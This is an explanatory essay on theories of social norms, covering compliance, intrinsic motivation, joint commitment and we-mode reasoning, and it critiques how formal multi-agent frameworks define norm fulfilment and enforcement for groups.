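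Brennan and his co-authors disagree with Bicchieri about norms that nobody believes in. She describes communities in which most women dislike wearing a veil, but all wear one because each thinks the others consider it her religious duty. This can be a social norm on her account, because a false expectation can still lead people to comply. Brennan and his co-authors require people to know that others have the relevant attitude, so the practice isn't a norm on their definition if hardly anyone has it. Bicchieri's view seems better here, because a woman in such a community faces the same pressure whether or not her neighbours privately believe in the norm.

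Brennan and his co-authors hold that the main function of norms is to make people accountable to one another. This explains why Ben can complain to Dina about the pans and why she owes him an answer. But they could both have the attitude that supports such complaints and still not do the washing-up.

### A system for acquiring norms and acting on them

Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich consider the most striking feature of norms to be that people comply with them without an ulterior motive. *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich 2012), a chapter first published in 2006, proposes that humans are born with two linked mechanisms. The acquisition mechanism picks up cues that a norm prevails locally, works out what it requires and passes this to the implementation mechanism. The implementation mechanism stores the norm in a database, produces a motive to comply with it, detects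 violations and produces a motive to punish them.

For example, a small girl's family leaves its shoes at the door. She sees her father do it, and her mother tells her that nobody wears shoes indoors. Her acquisition mechanism infers the rule without any decision on her part. After that, she feels that she must take her shoes off, even when she is alone, and she is cross with an uncle who walks in wearing boots.

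This process skips a step that most of the artificial agents go through, in which the agent adopts a norm because it serves another goal. When Dina was an EMIL-A agent, she formed the goal of paying council tax only because she wanted to get on with her neighbours. Once the shoe rule is in the girl's database, she is motivated to follow it without considering what it would do for her.

Sripada and Stich call the motive intrinsic, meaning that people want to comply as an ultimate end and not as a means to something else. On their account, people may still break the norm or have other reasons to comply. The girl may keep her shoes on because the floor is freezing, or take them off partly to avoid a scolding. They claim that the intrinsic motive adds substantially to any motivation she gets from self-interest.

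Some of their evidence comes from child development. In a study of fifteen small-scale societies, much of the variation in adults' norms of fairness and cooperation was already present in children by age nine. A comparison of Hyde Park in Illinois with Bhubaneswar in India found that most of the differences in moral norms were in place by age seven. Their evidence that the motive is intrinsic comes mainly from experiments in which anonymous players cooperate, or pay to punish those who don't. They also borrow everyday examples from the economist Robert Frank, such as tipping at a highway restaurant that the customer will never revisit. Bicchieri's chapter uses the same kind of tipping as evidence against an internalised rule.

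They leave open what the database contains. It may hold sentences such as "do not steal". It may also hold vivid examples, such as someone taking money from a church collection plate, in which case people judge a new act by how closely it resembles the stored ones. Recent experience could then bring different examples to mind, so the same person might judge the same act differently on different days. Such an agent has adopted the norm without having anything like the exact copy that López y López and colleagues require.

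Psychologists and legal scholars use the word "intrinsic" differently. *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?*, a chapter on law and regulation, points out that psychologists usually apply it to activities that people do for their own sake, such as playing chess for fun. Hardly anybody pays tax for that reason. Legal scholars also count a sense of fairness or respect for a legitimate authority as intrinsic, although neither is about the activity itself. For practical purposes, the chapter suggests treating compliance as internalised when it happens without monitoring. This definition would suit a tax office, but it would also cover people who comply out of habit, and those who have Bicchieri's conditional preference and find other people's expectations reasonable.

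### Do people inherit a psychology of norms?

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes accepts that norms are crucial to human cooperation but doubts that people are born with mental mechanisms specialized for them. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) argues that people learn to comply with norms and enforce them partly through general-purpose processes that many other animals share. Children then develop a more explicit way of thinking about norms, using ordinary reasoning and their understanding of other minds. They learn this through contact with other people, somewhat as they learn to read, and she calls the result a "cognitive gadget". If she is right, parents and teachers pass on the ability to handle rules as well as the rules themselves.

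Heyes also objects to defining norms as rules when the subject is individual psychology. A written rule is easy to identify, but it isn't clear what makes something in a person's head a rule. Requiring it to be a sentence means assuming the answer to a question that research should settle, but without that requirement nobody knows quite what to look for. She would rather start from three kinds of observable behavior, namely complying, enforcing, and commenting on what others ought to do.

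Evan Westra and a co-author, Evans, replied by asking what people could be complying with, or enforcing, if not rules. She answered that compliant behaviour is whatever the rest of the group maintains by its reactions, which an observer can identify without knowing what is in anyone's head. By this definition, even monkeys could have simple norms, if newcomers learned to eat what the group eats because the others rewarded them for it or punished them for eating something else.

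Kim Sterelny suggested that people may think about norms in the same way they think about anything else, and that only the subject is special. She conceded that he may be right, in which case people would have even less mental machinery dedicated to norms than she proposes. Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy defended the possibility that humans inherit a capacity for sharing intentions and that norms grow out of it. She objected that supporters of this theory mostly collect evidence that agrees with it and seldom test it against a rival.

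She wants researchers to use such tests to find out whether children's surroundings contain enough information for them to learn a given ability. This challenges one of the best-known arguments for innateness. Sripada and Stich say that children punish people who break rules although hardly anyone teaches them to. But they also cite work by the psychologist Carolyn Pope Edwards in Kenya and New York State, which found that children who break rules get frequent instructions, commands and threats. Children who often hear adults threaten rule-breakers have plenty of opportunity to learn how to treat them.

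Jonathan Birch and Jordan Theriault complained that she had said far too little about the felt pressure to conform, and she agreed. The omission matters because the origin of the machinery doesn't settle whether adults have an intrinsic motive to follow norms. A boy may learn chess because his grandfather pays him to play, and still play at sixty for no reward. Likewise, a motive to follow norms could come entirely from childhood praise and scolding and later persist without them. However, it might fade faster once they stop than a motive that people are born to develop.

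### Accepting a norm and being in its grip

Hart's drivers and the girl with the shoes both seem to follow rules as rules, but their states of mind may differ. The philosopher Allan Gibbard distinguishes the two states in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Roughly, a person *accepts* a norm if she is ready to stand by it in honest discussion of what to do, feels bound to be consistent about it, and tends somewhat to act on it. She is *in the grip* of a norm if it moves her in a way that doesn't depend on her accepting it, and it may even conflict with what she accepts.

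Gibbard applies this to Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, which began at Yale in 1961. Milgram told volunteers they were helping with a study of learning and asked them to give a man in another room an electric shock for each wrong answer, raising the voltage each time. The man was an accomplice and felt nothing, but the volunteers heard signs of distress. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 went on to the last switch, marked 450 volts. Many of them sweated, trembled and protested, but continued when the experimenter told them to.

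On Gibbard's reading, the obedient subjects in Milgram's experiments accepted that the norm against hurting someone outweighed any duty to cooperate with the experimenter. Most of them would have said so if a friend had described the situation to them. But in the laboratory they were in the grip of norms of politeness and cooperation, which made it surprisingly hard to tell the experimenter they were leaving and motivated them more strongly than the norm they judged to be weightier.

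The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher instead think many volunteers continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed they were serving science. If so, those volunteers did accept a norm that required them to continue, at least at the time. Their visible distress fits Gibbard's reading better, though a conflict between two norms they accepted would explain it almost as well.

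The distinction between accepting a norm and being in its grip doesn't depend on Milgram's experiments. A man may have decided that there is nothing wrong with leaving food on his plate, and still be unable to do it at his mother's table. He is in the grip of a norm he rejects. Another man sincerely thinks people should give a tenth of their income to charity, but gives nothing. A theory with a single state called internalisation would misdescribe both men.

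Gibbard's distinction between accepting a norm and being in its grip also divides the philosophers from the psychologists. The attitudes that Brennan and his co-authors describe mostly fit acceptance, since they are largely judgements and expectations that a person could defend. The database that Sripada and Stich describe is closer to being in the grip of a norm. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* likens this machinery to "System 1" thinking, the psychologists' term for fast, automatic processes. A person could have a rule in her database without thinking well of it.

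### Where the predictions differ

Suppose Dina has grown up with a norm that people take their litter home from the beach. The two accounts of her motive make different predictions when her circumstances change:

| Change | Bicchieri | Sripada and Stich |
|---|---|---|
| Other people start leaving litter | She stops taking hers home once too few others do so | She keeps a motive to take it home, which the inconvenience may outweigh |
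| Nobody is watching | She stops if she acted from fear or a wish to please, and continues if she thinks others are right to expect it | She keeps the motive |
| She moves to a country without the norm | She stops once she learns what people there do and expect | She takes the motive with her |

An empty beach is a poor place to tell a conditional preference from an intrinsic motive. If Dina carries her litter home from it, she may have an intrinsic motive, or she may prefer to do so because she believes that most people do the same and would be right to expect it of her. Bicchieri's account rules out a simple fear of disapproval in this case, but it doesn't predict that Dina will leave her litter on the beach.

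A dirty beach is a better test, particularly if people still say that everyone should take their litter home. Dina then keeps her normative expectation but loses her empirical one. Bicchieri predicts that she will stop taking her litter home, because she needs both expectations. Sripada and Stich predict that she will still have an intrinsic motive to do so. Other motives can outweigh it, so a single dropped wrapper wouldn't refute their theory. But they must predict that she needs more temptation to litter than someone who never learned the norm. The sociologist Talcott Parsons had a stronger theory, that once a person has internalised a norm, other people's conformity makes no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the evidence from social psychology goes against this theory in several respects.

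Hart and Brennan predict more about what Dina says than about what she does. If she still accepts the norm, she will criticise people who litter and think it fair when others criticise her for littering.

In the third case, she moves to a country where everyone leaves litter on the sand, the council's staff collect it each evening, and nobody thinks worse of anyone for it. This removes both expectations and most of the harm, so a concern for the beach wouldn't explain why she carries her rubbish home. In earlier work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bicchieri argued that people use a norm from home as a default in new surroundings until its disadvantages clearly outweigh its benefits. Bicchieri can therefore explain why the woman would carry her litter home for a few weeks, but not for ten years. Sripada and Stich can explain the ten years, especially as they suspect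 that the mechanism for acquiring norms may slow down or stop after adolescence. An adult immigrant might then keep her old norms and never fully pick up the new ones.

Even this case depends on the wording of the stored rule. If Dina's database contains "take your litter home", she should still be motivated to do so after the move. If it contains "take your litter home where people do that", the rule no longer applies, and she will leave her wrapper on the sand, as Bicchieri predicts. A defender of intrinsic motives could explain away almost any lapse by adding such a condition to the rule. To make a distinct prediction, Sripada and Stich have to say in advance which norms people store without such conditions.

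## The norm as an attitude held jointly

Dina carries her litter home from the beach. Bicchieri's account explains this by Dina's preferences and expectations, and Sripada and Stich's account by one of her motives. On either account, a town has the norm roughly when enough residents have the same attitudes as Dina. The philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Margaret Gilbert argue that people can also hold a norm jointly, and that matching individual attitudes are not enough for this.

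The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes an example from John Searle in which people sitting around a park all run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, dancers make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. The people escaping the rain would each have run without the others, but each dancer runs because the troupe is performing. The rule that a class must clean its room together seems to call for something like the dancers' attitude.

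### Members and private persons

Tuomela distinguishes acting as a group member, which he calls the "we-mode", from acting as a private person, the "I-mode". *Mind the Economy/Justice 164*, a column in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, illustrates the we-mode with a taxpayer who sees his tax as a contribution to something the taxpayers are funding together. Another taxpayer, who pays because he fears an audit or a fine, acts in the I-mode.

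A private person can also want to help a group, so good will isn't enough to make someone a member in this sense. Tuomela, in *Response to Kirk Ludwig’s paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning*, lists three conditions:

- The member acts for a group reason, such as the fact that the class has accepted the job of cleaning its room.
- The members are collectively committed to the goal, and one who wants to withdraw normally needs the group's permission.
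- The group's goal meets the collectivity condition, which means that it is satisfied for one member only if it is satisfied for all of them.

Preyer and Peter sum up the collectivity condition as "necessarily being in the same boat". The class can't achieve its goal for Amina without also achieving it for her classmate Omar, because they share one goal and one room.

Thirty private wishes for a clean room would also come true at the same moment, so they seem to meet the condition too. Tuomela answers with the example of a group that builds a bridge. If each person only has a personal goal that they build it together, somebody has to add these goals up and call the result the group's goal. In the we-mode there is a single goal from the start, and each member accepts that "our goal is to build the bridge". So if Omar stops caring about the room, he loses his private wish, but cleaning it remains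 his goal as a member of the class until the class gives up the goal or releases him from it.

Tuomela also has a theory of norms, which *On the Concept of Basic Social Norms* (Detel 2008) summarises. A *rule norm*, such as the council tax, comes from an authority that represents the group and can tell members what they ought to do. A *proper social norm*, such as queueing, rests on mutual belief and needs no authority. Members believe that they ought to queue, believe that the others believe it, and so on. They also expect one another to queue. With both kinds of norm, many members comply or are disposed to, some of them because they believe they ought to. Members also know that they face pressure, through the authority's penalties under a rule norm and other people's disapproval under a social norm.

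Both definitions have the form "every member ought to do task T in situation C". That fits the tax and the queue but fits the classroom badly, because the classroom rule doesn't give any particular child a task. Tuomela needs the rest of his theory to get from that rule to a task for Amina.

### What the members owe one another

*A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) starts with an example in which Marta and José are walking to the bank together and José suddenly stops. Marta can demand that he explain himself or keep going, and she can rebuke him, but it isn't obvious that a passer-by could. If José says he is going home, Marta may feel that he should have asked her to agree first. Gilbert concludes that José owes it to Marta to keep walking.

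Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment. In the basic case, people enter one by openly expressing that they are ready to be committed together, and they must all know that they have done so. They can also commit themselves to letting one person decide for them. Once the commitment exists, there is something they ought to do collectively, and a change of mood doesn't release anyone from it. No party can cancel it alone unless they all understood from the beginning that anyone could. In Gilbert's example of such an understanding, Patty and Fred meet on Fifth Avenue and walk along talking for as long as it suits them both, so Patty can stop whenever she likes.

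Each party owes conformity to the others because they all made the commitment together. Marta helped to determine what José ought to do, so she can demand it as, in a sense, hers. Gilbert distinguishes this obligation from a moral one. In her sense, a burglar owes it to the rest of the gang to turn up, although morally he should stay at home.

Gilbert uses joint commitment to define a group's goal. Two people have the collective goal G if they are jointly committed to endorse G "as a body", which means that between them they act as a single endorser of G would. Similarly, in Detel's description of her account of norms, a group has a rule when its members are jointly committed to accepting the rule as a body. In *Social Rules* (1999), Gilbert offers this account as an alternative to Hart's and argues that it explains why people feel bound by a rule, a feeling Hart noticed but played down.

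On this definition, a group can have a goal that none of its members personally has. Marta and José can have the collective goal of walking to the bank even if Marta plans to pick a quarrel halfway there and José plans to complain about his knee, each hoping to end the walk. A class could be committed to cleaning its room even if every child would rather be outside. The definition suits norms well because they often require things that nobody feels like doing.

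### From "we must" to "I must"

A joint commitment doesn't get the floor swept until some child forms the goal of sweeping it. If the class has accepted the rule and divided the work, Amina can reason as follows:

1. We are to clean the classroom.
2. To do that, we need to sweep the floor, wipe the desks and empty the bins.
3. We have given the floor to Amina.
4. So my part is to sweep the floor.

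Sweeping the floor then becomes Amina's goal. Tuomela gives the example of a group whose goal is to paint its house. One member gets the goal of painting the window panes from the group's goal and the members' beliefs about how to achieve it. A BDI agent does something similar when it breaks a goal down into steps, but in Amina's case the plan belongs to the class, and she takes on one step of it.

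Gilbert thinks accepting the collective goal is enough to motivate Amina. Someone may likewise rush forward because "we are storming the Bastille," even if he has no personal wish to see it fall. Amina knows she can't cancel the commitment and owes her share to her classmates, who can rebuke her if she doesn't do it. According to Conte and Castelfranchi, Ben needed a further reason to adopt the council's demand, whereas Amina's reason comes with the commitment. One could object that she is only avoiding rebukes.

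Tuomela adds that achieving the group's goal necessarily satisfies the members' smaller goals too. Whether it does depends on how one describes the smaller goals. When Amina goes home ill and Omar sweeps the floor instead, her goal is satisfied if it was that the floor be swept, but not if it was to sweep the floor herself.

The framework of López y López and colleagues would instead give each child a copy of the whole norm. Each of the thirty children would then have the goal of a clean classroom, but none of these goals specifies a child's share of the work. Amina might try to clean the whole room, or she might see the others at work and conclude that the room will soon be clean without her. A designer could avoid this by writing a separate norm for each task, but someone would have to divide the work in advance, and no child would hold a norm about the whole room.

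### When a child is absent or nobody has divided the work

Suppose Amina is ill on the day. If each child has a separate norm for one task, the other twenty-nine can all comply and still leave the floor dirty. It works better if each child has a copy of the whole norm, because every child's goal then includes a clean floor. But no particular child is assigned to sweep, so five children may try to do it, or nobody may.

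If the children hold the norm jointly, they still accept that they are to clean the classroom, but their division of the work has broken down and they have to revise it. Gilbert's account allows for this, because each party is committed to act in a way that, together with what the others do, fulfils the joint commitment. What Omar has to do therefore depends on whether Amina is there, and it can also depend on what others have already done. In Gilbert's example, two people are giving a room a single coat of paint, and neither should paint a wall that the other has just finished.

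Gilbert also treats illness differently from truancy. Someone who is too ill to continue only has to say so, but if Amina leaves to play football, she should have asked the others first, and they can complain. Separate copies of the norm don't give any child a claim on another, though a designer could add such a claim as a further norm.

If nobody has divided the work, Amina can't infer which part is hers, only that the class has to settle who does what. Gilbert says that a joint commitment provides a framework for negotiating this, so Amina's first goal is to help with the negotiation. Children who each held the attitude separately might negotiate too, since they all want the room clean, but they wouldn't owe it to each other to take part.

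Tuomela thinks members can sometimes work out their parts without talking. He illustrates this with a game called Hi-Lo, which the children could play with tables that take two people to carry. If Amina and Omar both go to the hall end of a table, they move it into the hall, which is worth 3 to each. If they both go to the corridor end, they move it into the corridor, which is worth 1 to each. If they go to different ends, they get nothing.

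As a member, Amina reasons that she and Omar intend to do what is best for the group, that moving the table into the hall is best, and that she should therefore go to the hall end. If she reasoned as a private person who wants to help the group, she would conclude only that she should go to the same end as Omar, whether hall or corridor, so she still wouldn't know where to go.

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig objects that private persons can use the members' argument too. If both know that they both want what is best for the group, and only one option is best, each knows what to do. Tuomela replies that private persons choose separately and can never be quite sure what the other will do. He relies on Michael Bacharach's theorem about equilibria, which are combinations of choices that nobody can improve on by changing only their own choice. Even if both private persons are certain to act for the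 group, meeting at the corridor end is an equilibrium, because either one would make things worse by moving alone. For a team that chooses as a unit, the only equilibrium is meeting at the hall end.

The theorem marks a difference between the two kinds of reasoning, but in practice it is hard to imagine two people who know all this and still meet at the corridor end. Ludwig also points out that thinking as a group doesn't help when no option is uniquely best. This is usual in a classroom, where it makes no difference whether Amina sweeps and Omar wipes the desks or the other way round.

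### The charge of circularity

When Amina thinks of "my part", she means her part in something the class does together. Using attitudes like hers to explain what it is to do something together therefore seems circular. Butterfill, in *Joint Action*, quotes a version of this objection from Schweikard and Schmid, who ask how a person can refer to a joint activity before there is any jointness to refer to.

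In 1988, Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller tried to define joint action in terms of ordinary intentions. On their account, a member intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this. Searle's counterexample is a graduating business school class who have all read Adam Smith, and who each intend to help humanity by pursuing their own profit. They seem to fit the definition, but they aren't acting together. Tuomela and Miller could exclude them by requiring that each member intend to do her part in a *joint* action, but this would make the definition circular.

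Gilbert's account faces a similar charge of circularity. When people express their readiness to one another, they already seem to be doing something together. Detel adds that Gilbert explains a group's rule as the joint acceptance of a rule, which takes the idea of a rule for granted.

Gilbert treats joint commitment as basic and doesn't define it in other terms. This avoids the circle, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the concern that it may only redescribe the obligations it is supposed to explain. *Collectivity and Circularity* offers a more informative reply by arguing that participants need only a causal idea of collectivity. Thirty children who take the same short cut can wear a path in the grass without anyone intending it. Amina can likewise think of the clean room as something the children will bring about between them, even if she has no concept of joint action.

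The circle may also be harmless, depending on what the account is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* mention that an account of what joint action consists in might tolerate attitudes that refer to joint action. Similarly, banknotes are money partly because people think of them as money. The circle does little harm to an explanation of how Amina comes to sweep the floor, because that explanation can start from an idea of "us" that she already has.

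### Whether separate attitudes would be enough

An individualist might say that the class accepts the rule if most of the children accept it and this is common knowledge among them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes the corresponding view of group belief and a counterexample from Gilbert. Suppose a company's dress code committee and phone system committee happen to have the same members. It might be common knowledge among them that they all disapprove of spandex at work. The dress code committee could then have a view on spandex while the phone committee had none, even though the individual opinions and common knowledge are the same for both.

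This is a good argument against the simple formula, but Michael Bratman has a richer formula, in which Amina intends that the class clean the room and that her plans fit together with the other children's. She can work out her part from these intentions as easily as from "we are to clean the classroom".

J. David Velleman has questioned whether anyone can have such an intention, since people can intend only what is up to them, and Amina doesn't decide what the class does. Bratman replies that she can intend it if she can reasonably predict that the others will do their share, just as someone can intend to sunbathe this afternoon if the forecast is good. That seems right for a reliable class, but not for one in which half the children look likely to leave.

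Bratman's account doesn't include the obligations that Gilbert considers essential. He accepts that people who act together usually have them, but he derives them from a moral principle that people should meet expectations they have deliberately created. He gives the example of a pillager and a lazy plunderer who raid a village together. The raid is so wrong that the plunderer can't be obliged to do his share, yet the two are acting together. Gilbert answers that the plunderer is obliged, but not morally. The pillager would certainly complain if he didn't do his share, and "we agreed to do this" would be an intelligible complaint. But many philosophers think it is too strong to say that no one may withdraw alone, and prefer a weaker commitment that people can leave.

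Other critics doubt that Tuomela can separate members from private persons who support the group. In *Joint actions*, Seumas Miller (2023), who is not Tuomela's co-author of the same surname, argues that if Tuomela can't, the distinction between the we-mode and the I-mode is itself in question. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls Tuomela's notion of a private person somewhat opaque and, where it is clear, question-begging. Tuomela concedes that private persons can sometimes achieve the same results as members, for example if they make agreements and keep them. An observer would then see little difference between the two on an ordinary cleaning day.

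Gilbert's theory is harder to apply to large groups because it requires people to express their readiness. The children may have done so by telling one another that they would clean the room, but Dina did not express readiness for anything when she moved to a town with a council tax. Gilbert has wondered whether this requirement limits how far her theory can explain political obligation. In *What are social norms?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2026) also base norms on interaction between people, but they require less of it. On their account, people make a norm by expressing support for it to one another, often without words. Frowning at someone who jumps a queue could presumably help make a norm in this way.

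### Norms without normative attitudes

The philosopher Stephen Butterfill goes further in his 2025 notes *Norms-like Patterns* and asks whether a group could have something like a norm if nobody had any attitude towards it. For example, the children might smile at classmates who stay to clean and scowl at those who leave. Butterfill calls an act of rewarding, punishing or signalling compliance "normatively catalytic" if it helps to uphold a pattern of behaviour. A *norm-like pattern* is one that exists because of such acts, at least some of which have the collective goal of upholding it.

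Butterfill uses "goal" to mean an outcome to which actions are directed, not a state of mind. Several people's actions have a collective goal if the actions taken together, and not just separately, are directed to an outcome. They meet this condition if they are coordinated in a way that would normally make the outcome more likely. The smiles and scowls could therefore have the collective goal of keeping everyone cleaning, although no child has ever thought that people ought to clean or that "we" are doing anything.

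Reinforcement learning could produce such behaviour if children are rewarded for scowling at shirkers and so do it more often. Butterfill takes this idea partly from Heyes. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, used reinforcement learning to train simulated foragers, which learned to avoid forbidden berries and to punish others for eating them. However, the designers chose the rule and rewarded the foragers for punishing violators. The experiment shows that simple learning can sustain compliance and enforcement, but not that such learning gives the punishments a collective goal.

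If Butterfill is right, people can uphold a norm-like pattern together without Tuomela's joint acceptance, Gilbert's joint commitment, the expectations that Bicchieri requires or the judgements that Brennan and his co-authors emphasise. But his view only partly supports individualism, because a collective goal is more than a set of matching individual ones. On this view, norms in Hart's sense are a special case in which normative attitudes lead people to reward and punish.

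The definition excludes some ordinary rules. If only the teacher rewards or punishes, the pattern isn't norm-like, because one person's acts can't have a collective goal. A norm-like pattern also doesn't provide the reasoning by which Amina inferred her own task from the class's. A child who empties the bins because it has always earned her smiles has no premise from which to infer that she should sweep the floor when Amina is away. She may sweep it anyway, but only if she happens to generalize that far from what she has learned.

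Butterfill himself raises a dilemma. If a pattern comes only from natural selection or reinforcement learning, nobody has a reason to conform to it. If it comes from normative attitudes, people have guidance, but of the kind he was trying to do without. He conjectures that feelings such as disgust and social pain exist partly to help people create shared patterns. He thinks that people who impose a pattern on themselves in this way can reasonably judge that they should conform, even if they don't know why.

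He acknowledges that the measured effects of such feelings on moral judgement are small and vary from person to person. Having the feeling is also different from having a reason to act on it. A boy who feels ashamed when he slips out early has a motive to stay and clean, but the same kind of shame could keep him from talking to a new girl whom the rest of the class shuns.

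## When a norm with many addressees is fulfilled

When some addressees of a norm have done their part and others haven't, it isn't obvious whether the norm itself counts as fulfilled. At morning break, a teacher has to decide whether the class has obeyed the rule about cleaning its room, regardless of how the children feel about the rule, when only some of them have cleaned. The council must make a similar decision in December, when most residents have paid their tax and a few haven't.

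López y López and colleagues point out that whether a norm counts as fulfilled may depend on who is asking and which group they are asking about. In a small group, an observer may call a norm fulfilled only when every addressee has complied, while in a large society, a certain proportion may be enough. They define fulfilment for one addressee at a time and don't choose between these tests. Defining it this way is one of their reasons for giving each addressee a separate adopted instance of the norm.

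### Counting taxpayers

Suppose a hamlet has ten adults. Ivy is a full-time student, so she is exempt from council tax. Seven of the other nine pay in November, including Ann, Ben and Dina. Gus and Hal don't. An observer who wants one verdict for the whole hamlet could reach either, depending on the test:

| Test | Count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who owes the tax has paid | 7 of 9 | Not fulfilled |
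| At least 75% of those who owe the tax have paid | 7 of 9, or 78% | Fulfilled |
| At least 75% of all adults have paid | 7 of 10, or 70% | Not fulfilled |
| At least 75% of all adults have paid or are exempt | 8 of 10, or 80% | Fulfilled |

In the framework of López y López and colleagues, Ivy is an addressee even though she is exempt, so "a proportion of the addressees" means a proportion of ten. This is a poor way to count, because in a university town where 30% of adults are students, compliance could never reach 75%, even if everyone who owed the tax paid it. Counting exempt people as if they had complied would make the norm too easy to fulfill. In a town where 75% of adults were students, it would be fulfilled even if nobody paid. It seems best to count only the nine people who owe the tax.

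The 75% threshold doesn't come from the tax rule, and another observer could just as reasonably choose 60% or 95%. A threshold is useful for describing how well a norm works in a population. Newcomers need such a figure if they wonder whether people here really pay, as do people with Bicchieri's conditional preference, who want to know whether enough others pay. But the council can't fine the hamlet as a whole for a payment rate of 78%. It has to know who hasn't paid, and Hal can't defend himself by pointing out that most of his neighbours have.

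### A flaw in the formal definition

Lopez y Lopez gives a formal version of fulfilment for a single addressee. For an instance *i* and a state of the world *s*:

fulfilled(i, s) ⇔ every required outcome of i is satisfied in s

An outcome is satisfied in a state if it follows logically from a description of that state. The addressee doesn't appear anywhere in this definition, which causes trouble when two people have instances of the same norm:

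1. Ann's instance has the same required outcomes as the public norm, because an instance may differ from its norm only in its addressee.
2. Hal's instance has the same required outcomes as the public norm, for the same reason.
3. So Ann's and Hal's instances have the same required outcomes.
4. Whether an instance is fulfilled depends only on its required outcomes and the state of the world.
5. So in any given state, either both instances are fulfilled or neither is.

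This defeats the purpose of giving each addressee a separate instance. The required outcome, "the tax is paid", can be read in two ways. If a single payment makes it true, Ann's payment also fulfils Hal's instance. If it becomes true only when everybody has paid, Hal's refusal leaves Ann's instance unfulfilled. On both readings, either all instances are fulfilled or none are, so the observer in the hamlet could never get a count of seven.

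If the norm listed each person's payment as a separate required outcome, paid(Ann), paid(Ben) and so on to paid(Hal), each instance of the norm would inherit the whole list. Ann's instance would still not be fulfilled until everyone had paid.

The repair is to put a blank in the norm and fill it in for each addressee. The public norm requires paid(*x*), where *x* stands for the addressee, so Ann's instance requires paid(Ann) and Hal's requires paid(Hal). The definition of an instance must change so that an instance matches the norm after the addressee's name replaces *x*, but the definition of fulfilment can stay as it is. In the hamlet, paid(Ann) is true and paid(Hal) is false in the same state, so Ann's instance is fulfilled and Hal's is not. The drawback is that a norm and its instances are no longer quite the same kind of object, because only the norm has a blank. This seems a minor drawback,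 since the reviewer with five papers needed a blank as well.

Other parts of the norm need the same treatment. López y López and colleagues describe exceptions as states in which all the addressees are immune from punishment. If the exception is "being a full-time student", without saying who, Ivy's enrolment at university might excuse the whole hamlet. The exception should be student(*x*). Even then, the formal rule for activating an instance checks only its context (here, that it is November), not its exceptions. Ivy's instance would therefore become active with the rest, and would be listed as unfulfilled when she didn't pay. López y López counts an agent with an unfulfilled instance as an offender, so the model also needs a check for exceptions.

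Some norms work better without the repair. Aldewereld and colleagues mention a project team whose members must file a report within 48 hours of each meeting. When one member files it, all of them have complied. If the required outcome were filed(*x*), the other four members of a team of five would count as violators. If the outcome is "the report is filed", all five instances of the norm get the same verdict, as they should. The original definition therefore works for norms that require one shared result, but not for norms like council tax that require something separate from each person. A designer has to decide which kind of outcome each norm requires.

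### When one failure activates another norm

Whether an instance of a norm has been fulfilled often matters because other norms depend on it. Lopez y Lopez calls norms *interlocking* when complying or failing to comply with one, the primary norm, activates another, the secondary norm. For example, when employees have done their work, their employer becomes obliged to pay them.

An enforcement norm is a secondary norm that takes effect when someone violates a primary norm, and it requires somebody to carry out every punishment attached to that primary norm. In one of Lopez y Lopez's examples, a university requires students to pay for their accommodation, and another norm sets out what the hall managers must do if a student refuses. Punishing the student is then the managers' job alone. Without this restriction, several people might punish the same student, or someone might demand an unjust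 punishment out of self-interest. But the managers may also neglect their duty, so the university may want a further norm for punishing managers who do, and another for whoever is supposed to punish them. Lopez y Lopez lets the people who create the norms decide where to stop.

One addressee's failure is enough to activate an enforcement norm. In the hamlet, if each instance of the norm names its addressee, the treasurer must fine Hal if Hal doesn't pay and Gus if Gus doesn't. Without names, all ten instances would be unfulfilled together, and she couldn't tell from them whom to fine. If she then fined Hal, the outcome "the fine is paid" would be true, so everyone would count as punished.

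Likewise, a norm that rewards compliance becomes active as soon as one addressee complies. This works for a factory that pays each worker who produces enough pieces, but not for one that promises a bonus only if *every* worker reaches the target, because the first worker to finish would earn the bonus for all of them. It also doesn't work for a rule that the county takes over tax collection if fewer than 75% of those who owe the tax have paid. A designer could write these conditions into the secondary norm, but only by counting across all instances of the primary norm.

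The formal test for non-compliance is also too broad. It treats the primary norm as violated whenever the circumstances in which the secondary norm applies don't logically imply that the primary norm's outcome holds. Suppose a museum requires visitors to leave umbrellas at the door when it is raining. Rain doesn't imply that anybody has paid council tax, so the umbrella rule counts as interlocked with the norm to pay it. To avoid this, the test should require the circumstances to imply that the tax is *unpaid*.

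### Who acts and who answers for it

In all these cases, the person who must act is also an addressee, and usually the one who suffers if nothing happens. Aldewereld and colleagues separate these roles. The *addressees* are the agents to whom the norm applies. The *actors* should bring about the required outcome, or refrain from bringing about a forbidden one. The *responsibles* must make sure the norm is upheld, and others can punish them if it isn't.

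A law that children under 16 must attend school addresses the children, who are also the actors, but their parents are responsible. A removal company that has agreed to move a household's belongings is both the addressee and the responsible party. If it can't move the piano itself, it has to find a specialist, who becomes the actor.

Aldewereld and colleagues then classify group norms by who acts and who is responsible. In both respects, it may be each member individually, an appointed representative, or the group as a whole:

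| | Each member is responsible | A representative is responsible | The whole group is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member acts | Committee members must return their reviews by the deadline | Employees must do a task, but management takes the blame if it goes wrong | Every child must clean their own table, or the class misses break |
| A representative acts | The group leader must submit a report by noon, or every student in the group fails | A secretary must take the minutes of a meeting, and the chairman answers for them | The child who broke the flowerpot must confess, or the class misses break |
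| The group acts together | No more than three children may enter a shop together | PhD students must pack their supervisor's things for a move, or the supervisor gets the blame | The children must clean the classroom together, or the class misses break |

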